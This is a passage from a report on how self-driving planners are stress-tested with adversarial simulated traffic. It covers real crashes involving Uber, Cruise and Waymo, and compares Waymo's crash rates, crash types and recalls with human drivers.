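On the same city streets, the UN model would have avoided only 7% of the crashes from STRIVE and 45% of those from SafeSim, both older generators. Engineers would therefore have learned nothing about the planner from most of STRIVE's crashes. A high share of avoidable crashes means that the tests are informative, but it doesn't show that the planner is dangerous or that such crashes are common.

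All three reference drivers would have avoided 74% of the crashes in the first row, and none would have avoided 2%, so about a quarter of the verdicts depend on which driver the regulator picks. The reference drivers can only brake, which probably explains part of the drop at roundabouts, where a human driver might steer to avoid a crash.

CARS does not yet cover pedestrians. In the kerb scene, its result would depend on whether the reference driver had already slowed down before the runner set off. Regulators face the same question when they decide what counts as "preventable".

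Unavoidable crashes can do harm in training as well, since a planner that keeps meeting them may learn to stop whenever somebody comes near. *World Models as Adversaries* reduces this risk by measuring *regret*:

regret = U(original planner) − U(planner in training)

with both planners facing the same attack. If nobody could have escaped, both score equally badly and the regret is about zero. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes a related idea, in which a "teacher" policy learns to create scenes that are difficult for a student policy but still solvable.

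Engineers can also learn more from a crash if they can trace its cause in the code. In *SafePlanner*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) tested Baidu's Apollo, whose planner consists of readable rules. They extracted 80 possible transitions between driving situations from the code and combined them with scripted behaviour by other vehicles. The software then kept varying the tests that came closest to failure, counting a car that stopped for good as a failure. Out of 20,635 tests, 520 showed dangerous or stuck behaviour, which the team traced to 15 root causes. They patched four of these, and the failures disappeared. An end-to-end network has no readable rules to patch, so its developers have to retrain it and test everything again.

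### From generated scenes to the road

Crash rates in generated scenes are a poor guide to crash rates on roads. In the earlier example with τ = 2, the sharp cut-in appears 126 times as often as in ordinary traffic, so an engineer estimating real risk must count each resulting crash as 1/126 of a crash, as in importance sampling. This correction relies on the traffic model's 0.1% probability for the cut-in, and learned models tend to underestimate rare behaviour. If sharp cut-ins really happen ten times as often as the model predicts, the estimated risk from them is a tenth of the true risk.

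The best evidence that adversarial training helps with more than the scenarios its generators produce comes from rare real scenes. The ADV-0 paper tested planners on near-collisions, hard braking and unusual movements found in Waymo's recordings, and left these scenes out of training. When the traffic reacted to the car, planners trained only on recorded traffic had a near miss in 90% of the scenes. Training with CAT cut this to 83%, and training with ADV-0 cut it to 63%. The shortest time to a collision averaged 0.6 s without adversarial training and 1.0 s with ADV-0, which is still barely enough for a car to react and brake.

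ADV-0 also comes with a theorem that gives a lower bound on performance in the real world:

J(real) ≥ J(adversary) − √2 · γ · V / (1 − γ) · √D

V is the highest value the planner could achieve, γ is the discount on later rewards, and D measures how far the adversary's traffic is from the ordinary traffic model. With γ = 0.99, V = 50 and D = 0.01, the subtracted term is 700. The planners in the experiments earned rewards of only about 45, so the guarantee is too weak to be useful. The theorem also assumes that real traffic stays close to the traffic model, and an erratic road user breaks that assumption.

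These studies have not shown that the gains carry over to public roads. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that they worked entirely in simulation and left out most of perception. Even moving between simulators can be hard. Sisask and colleagues' first policies made almost no progress in CARLA because its vehicles respond differently to steering and acceleration, and the policies worked only after the team varied these responses during training. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) addresses the missing perception by rendering simple images of each scene so that policies can learn from pixels. Plus (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, says that it trains with self-play and has a separate safety layer check every trajectory, but its statement is promotional and gives no crash figures.

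Pedestrians are the biggest gap in these simulations. In Distelzweig and colleagues' tests they repeat recorded tracks, and in the Tartu simulations they follow paths fixed in advance. Gigaflow's pedestrians do react, but *SHRED* (2026) points out that they move by the same equations as its vehicles. They therefore can't sidestep, or turn on the spot and run. *SHRED* gives pedestrians and cyclists their own ways of moving, rewards and goals, which would at least let a simulated pedestrian set off from the kerb as a real one does.

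## What crashes and fleet records on public roads show

On public roads, self-driving cars encounter pedestrians unlike those in simulators and drivers whose behaviour no engineer scripted. After a serious crash, investigators can often reconstruct what the car detected, what it predicted and planned, and whether any plan could still have prevented the crash. Crash rates leave out this detail, but they measure how often the system as a whole fails.

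### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h), and its radar detected her 5.6 s before impact. The test operator behind the wheel was looking down for most of that time, and her phone was streaming a television show.

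The software kept changing its mind about what it had detected:

| Time before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stays still |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8–2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stays still |
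| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history. Without that history, it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along its lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have given her the goal of crossing the road, because it assigned no goals to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed, but only after tracking them continuously as a pedestrian.

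The car could physically have stopped in time. At that speed, a car that brakes at 7 m/s², Uber's limit for automatic braking, after a 0.5 s delay stops in about 38 m. The car was that far away about 2 s before the impact, so it had more than 3 s to recognise the danger and still be able to stop.

Planning made the result worse because the software held off braking for one second after it recognised the emergency, 1.2 s before impact. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. By the end of the delay, hard braking could no longer prevent the collision, and the software was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. The car began to slow gently and hit her at 39 mph. If it had braked at 7 m/s² from the moment the software recognised the emergency, with the same 0.5 s delay, it would have hit her at about 31 mph,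 with roughly a third less energy. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake even when a collision is unavoidable.

### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but also hit her. Few prediction models would include the possibility of another vehicle throwing someone into the car's lane, and once that happens, the car has very little room to stop.

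The car's next decision was a planning failure. In a November 2023 recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, Cruise said the software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. The car therefore tried to pull out of traffic instead of staying where it was, and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 m). Pulling over is sensible after a minor scrape, and a planner that checks only for collisions ahead may not rule it out.

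California had suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars by then, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Santa Monica, 2026

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of the last of five vehicles queuing in the southbound lane and crossed quickly between the front of that vehicle and a Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo was travelling north at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the regulator's investigation, reports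 that she ran from behind a double-parked SUV. In both accounts, the SUV probably kept the car from detecting her earlier.

According to KFI AM 640's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near School, NHTSA Launches Investigation* (2026), Waymo said that its technology detected the child as soon as she emerged and that the car hit her at under 6 mph. Waymo also cited a model in which a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, with more than five times the energy.

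The two speeds also show how narrowly the car failed to stop. For a given braking strength, the braking distance is proportional to the difference between the squares of the starting and final speeds. The car went from 17 mph to 6 mph, so the fastest start from which it could have stopped in the same distance is

√(17² − 6²) = √253 ≈ 15.9 mph

If the car had been travelling at less than about 16 mph, 1 or 2 mph slower than it was, it would have stopped before it reached her. The speed limit had been 15 mph until about 40 feet (12 m) before the crash site. At that speed, a car that braked at 6 m/s² after 0.5 s would have stopped almost a metre short of her. She came from the car's left and was already level with its right headlight, so the car would probably also have missed her if it had arrived a few tenths of a second later.

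Waymo's comparison is reasonable evidence that the car reacted quickly. If the human in the model brakes as hard as the car did, a 14 mph impact means the human started braking about a third of a second later than the car. But the model also assumes that the human was approaching at 17 mph, and the main question for investigators is whether that speed was suitable. NHTSA is asking whether the car was cautious enough for a school at drop-off time, with children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency also plans to examine how closely the software keeps to speed limits around schools, and what the car did after the impact.

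Detection and braking both seem to have worked here. The remaining question is how fast to drive past a row of vehicles that could hide a child, a trade-off that planners for hidden road users try to settle in advance. The car was travelling at 7.6 m/s, slower than the cautious 8 m/s in the kerb scene, but a regulator could reasonably decide that a street outside a school calls for an even lower speed.

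NHTSA opened its investigation, PE26001, on 28 January 2026. Neither it nor NTSB appears to have published a conclusion by early December.

### When another driver causes the crash

Other crash reports describe behaviour that leaves the car with far fewer options. US rules require companies to report serious crashes to NHTSA, and The Machine Record, an online registry, summarises or reproduces many of these reports. Waymo wrote the accounts below, so they may favour the car.

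The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* describes a September 2026 collision in Los Angeles. An SUV crossed a junction at high speed, cut across three lanes and drove toward the Waymo against traffic. The Waymo began to slow, but the SUV hit it head-on and pushed it back into a streetlight. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries.

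The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* describes a crash in the same city on 26 July, in which a driver hit a pedestrian, then crossed the double yellow lines and struck a Waymo carrying two riders. Both riders reported injuries. The Machine Record also reports that in Miami Beach that month, a Waymo had stopped for a car pulling out into the road. The car then made a U-turn and hit a cyclist, whose bicycle slid into the front of the Waymo.

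In the Miami Beach crash, the Waymo had already done everything a planner could have made it do. Braking helps only a little in a head-on crash. If a car travelling at 12 m/s meets an SUV coming at 25 m/s, they close at 37 m/s. With 1 s of warning and a 0.5 s delay before braking, the car can slow to 9 m/s, which cuts the closing speed only to 34 m/s. Even a complete stop would cut it by only a third. Swerving could help more if the next lane or the kerb is free, but the car may wrongly predict which way the other driver will go.

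A stationary car can also be hit. The Machine Record reports that in Atlanta in September 2026, a driver pulled into a left-turn lane and ran into the back of a Waymo waiting at a red light. More cautious driving by the Waymo would not have prevented the crash.

These cases come from crash reports, so they leave out every red-light runner that a car avoided. Waymo has tried to measure such avoidance in simulation, using reconstructions of fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. The second figure suggests that a quick reaction can prevent most fatal crashes that another driver starts. But it comes from the company's own simulation of crashes in a single city, and simulated drivers may not behave as real ones would.

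### How the fleet compares with human drivers

The latest comparison on Waymo's safety page covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta through June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
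| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The Waymo figures come from its crash reports to NHTSA and include crashes that were other people's fault. The human figures come from police reports and mileage data for the same areas. Waymo's researchers leave out motorways and give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. They also raise the human injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers never report to the police.

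Without that last adjustment, which critics could easily question, the human injury rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The airbag comparison has no such adjustment and shows the same 82% reduction.

Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California now have no passenger. This must lower the injury count somewhat, but it can't explain the airbag figures, because airbags deploy whether or not anybody is in the seat, or the figures for pedestrians, who are outside the car.

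The benchmark also includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers, so it doesn't represent how a sober, attentive person drives. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to build a benchmark for attentive drivers. As a rough check, if half of all human injury crashes disappeared and the mileage stayed the same, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower than the human rate. The method doesn't correct for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars keep to urban roads the company has mapped in advance.

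An independent study supports the general finding but shows a smaller effect. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a safety institute funded by US car insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

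The overall crash rate was 68% lower than for human drivers, and the injury crash rate was 81% lower. The overall reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4% higher than for humans, but the sample was small. IIHS notes that about half of all human crashes go unreported, so the comparison may well understate the difference.

Only Waymo can be assessed in this way. IIHS also counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and ten involving Zoox, but neither company published its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. US rules require companies to report crashes but not miles. The crash data also needed heavy cleaning, and IIHS considers the reporting system too weak to monitor a large expansion.

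### Rare behaviour inside an average

The breakdown by crash type is more informative about erratic road users than the totals are. The table compares the airbag crashes in Waymo's data with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. In a secondary crash, the car is caught up in a collision that began between others, as on Venice Boulevard.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
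|---|---|---|
| At a junction | 241 | 12 |
| Single vehicle | 54 | 0 |
| Sideways, such as during a lane change | 23 | 3 |
| Front to rear | 57 | 34 |
| Secondary | 30 | 19 |
| Head-on | 13 | 9 |

Junction crashes fell by 95%. Red-light runners cause many of these crashes, so a car that watches the crossing traffic evidently avoids many of them. The reductions are much smaller in the last three rows, where a car can do least about someone else's mistake. For secondary and head-on crashes, they are too small to be statistically significant. Those three types make up 62 of Waymo's roughly 80 airbag crashes but less than a quarter of those expected of human drivers.

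The published totals in the front-to-rear row combine crashes in which a Waymo hit the vehicle ahead with crashes in which another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. A car that brakes unexpectedly may contribute to being hit, so over-caution could have helped cause some of these crashes.

The overall record with pedestrians is strong. The fleet had seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, where human drivers would have had 93. Chance alone could easily have put the fleet's count anywhere from about three to 14, and the reduction would still be at least 84%.

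How strong this evidence is for pedestrians who dart out depends on their share of the 93 crashes in the human total. If they account for a third, a fleet that handled them no better than people do would have had about 31 such crashes, which a total of seven rules out. If they account for only 5%, the same fleet would have had about five. All five could be among the seven, so the fleet might be no better than people at this one task and still have far fewer crashes overall.

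If a type of crash has not occurred in 271 million miles, its true rate could still be as high as one in 90 million miles, at 95% confidence. At the fleet's current 4 million miles a week, that would mean one roughly every five months, and more often as the fleet grows. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw statistically significant conclusions about deaths.

The average also pools many versions of the software, so the next release may drive differently. And it reflects how people behave around robotaxis today, which could change if more of them copy the man in Denver.

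Crash statistics leave out some dangerous driving. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that on 6 November 2026 the regulator began examining whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after Waymo said the fix was fully in place. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

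Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, so these incidents don't raise its crash rate. But children who step out in front of a stopped bus rely on every driver to wait, and a car that passes the bus could hit one of them.

Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo also recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles at the end of November. Some had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand. In both cases, people nearby had to predict what an erratic robotaxi would do.
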